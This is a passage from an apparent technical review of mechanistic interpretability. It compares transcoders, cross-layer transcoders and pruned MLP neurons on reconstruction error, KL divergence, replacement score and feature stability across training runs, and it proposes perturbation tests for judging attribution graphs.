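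In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a larger disagreement between the measures. They kept only the strongest neurons in each MLP of several open models, without any transcoder. Alone, these neurons approximated the MLPs poorly, with an FVU above 1 on Gemma 3 4B. They then trained one matrix per layer to correct the pruned output. The corrected neurons had a lower KL divergence than transcoders at a similar L0, but a considerably higher FVU. Adding a skip term to the correction lowered FVU but not KL divergence. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without being relevant to the model's behaviour.

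The comparison may favour the neurons because their correction was trained partly on the KL divergence, which ordinary transcoder training does not use. The GPT-2 experiment shows how much such training can lower it. The result for the skip term also contrasts with Paulo and colleagues' finding on Pythia that a skip transcoder damaged the model's predictions less than a plain one. The trained matrix may have left little for Shabalin and Piotrowski's skip term to improve by the time they added it.

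The methods ranked in yet another order on replacement score. On 30 prompts, at an L0 of 10 to 100 per token, graphs made with Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than graphs made with pruned neurons, but graphs made with TopK transcoders did not. Gemma Scope transcoders therefore did better than neurons on the measure most relevant to attribution graphs, despite doing worse on the output match. Shabalin and Piotrowski still found the neuron graphs useful for tracing circuits.

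### Which features correspond to something in the model

Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked for parts of the transcoders that have a counterpart in the MLP. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both closely match those of one neuron. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. The neuron features alone reached the same value, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. Neuron features also have a causal role in Llama-3.1-8B, where removing the contributions of those involved in arithmetic cut the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

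They then trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and counted the features that had a close match in the other run:

| Features in the transcoder | Features with a match | Share of activations from matched features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 29.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 13.7% |

In a transcoder with 256,000 features, about four fifths of the activations come from features that a second training run didn't closely reproduce. Two researchers with equally good transcoders could therefore build graphs for the same prompt with mostly different nodes. Widening the transcoder lowers FVU but adds few stable features. The widest has 22,000 of them, close to the 20,480 units you get by counting each of the layer's neurons twice, once per sign.

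The test is strict, since a match requires a cosine above 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder, and it covers only one layer. JumpReLU transcoders have many recurring features that are not neuron features. Features without a neuron counterpart can also be useful. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. They are unsure whether the model represents such phrases as units.

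Their evidence on CLTs is preliminary. In two open CLTs, the more a feature uses its cross-layer decoders, the less it resembles any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as a sign that cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a feature that several layers compute together wouldn't resemble a single neuron either, so the correlation can't distinguish a false shortcut from the kind of feature CLTs are meant to find.

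### Choosing L0 or a skip term

Someone who compares transcoders by FVU at equal L0 will nearly always add the skip term, because it lowered FVU in every comparison. But the skip term did not improve the graphs on GPT-2 at most sparsity levels, and it did not match the output more closely in the neuron experiment.

FVU can't be used to choose the L0 target either, because it keeps falling as more features become active. Comparing FVU at a fixed L0 can also be misleading, because in both toy models the false mechanism needs fewer active features for the same reconstruction and so has the lower error when L0 is low enough. This is another reason to train at a higher L0 than the final graph needs and prune afterwards, since pruning can leave a step out of the graph but can't cause the transcoder to learn a shortcut. The toy models don't show how high L0 has to be for a language model's transcoder.

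A sounder procedure would use FVU to reject clear failures, then compare the remaining transcoders on the same prompts by replacement score and perturbation tests. The tests should measure effects several layers after the intervention, where the predicted and actual effects don't automatically agree. They require running the original model but no new training, so they take little compute compared with training the transcoders.

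Suppressing a feature can also test a skip transcoder's skip paths. An edge that runs through W_skip implies that a later MLP responds linearly to the source feature's output. If a researcher suppresses the source feature and lets the MLPs in between respond freely, the target should change by about the edge's weight. If it doesn't, W_skip has probably fitted a correlation in the training data that the MLP doesn't use.
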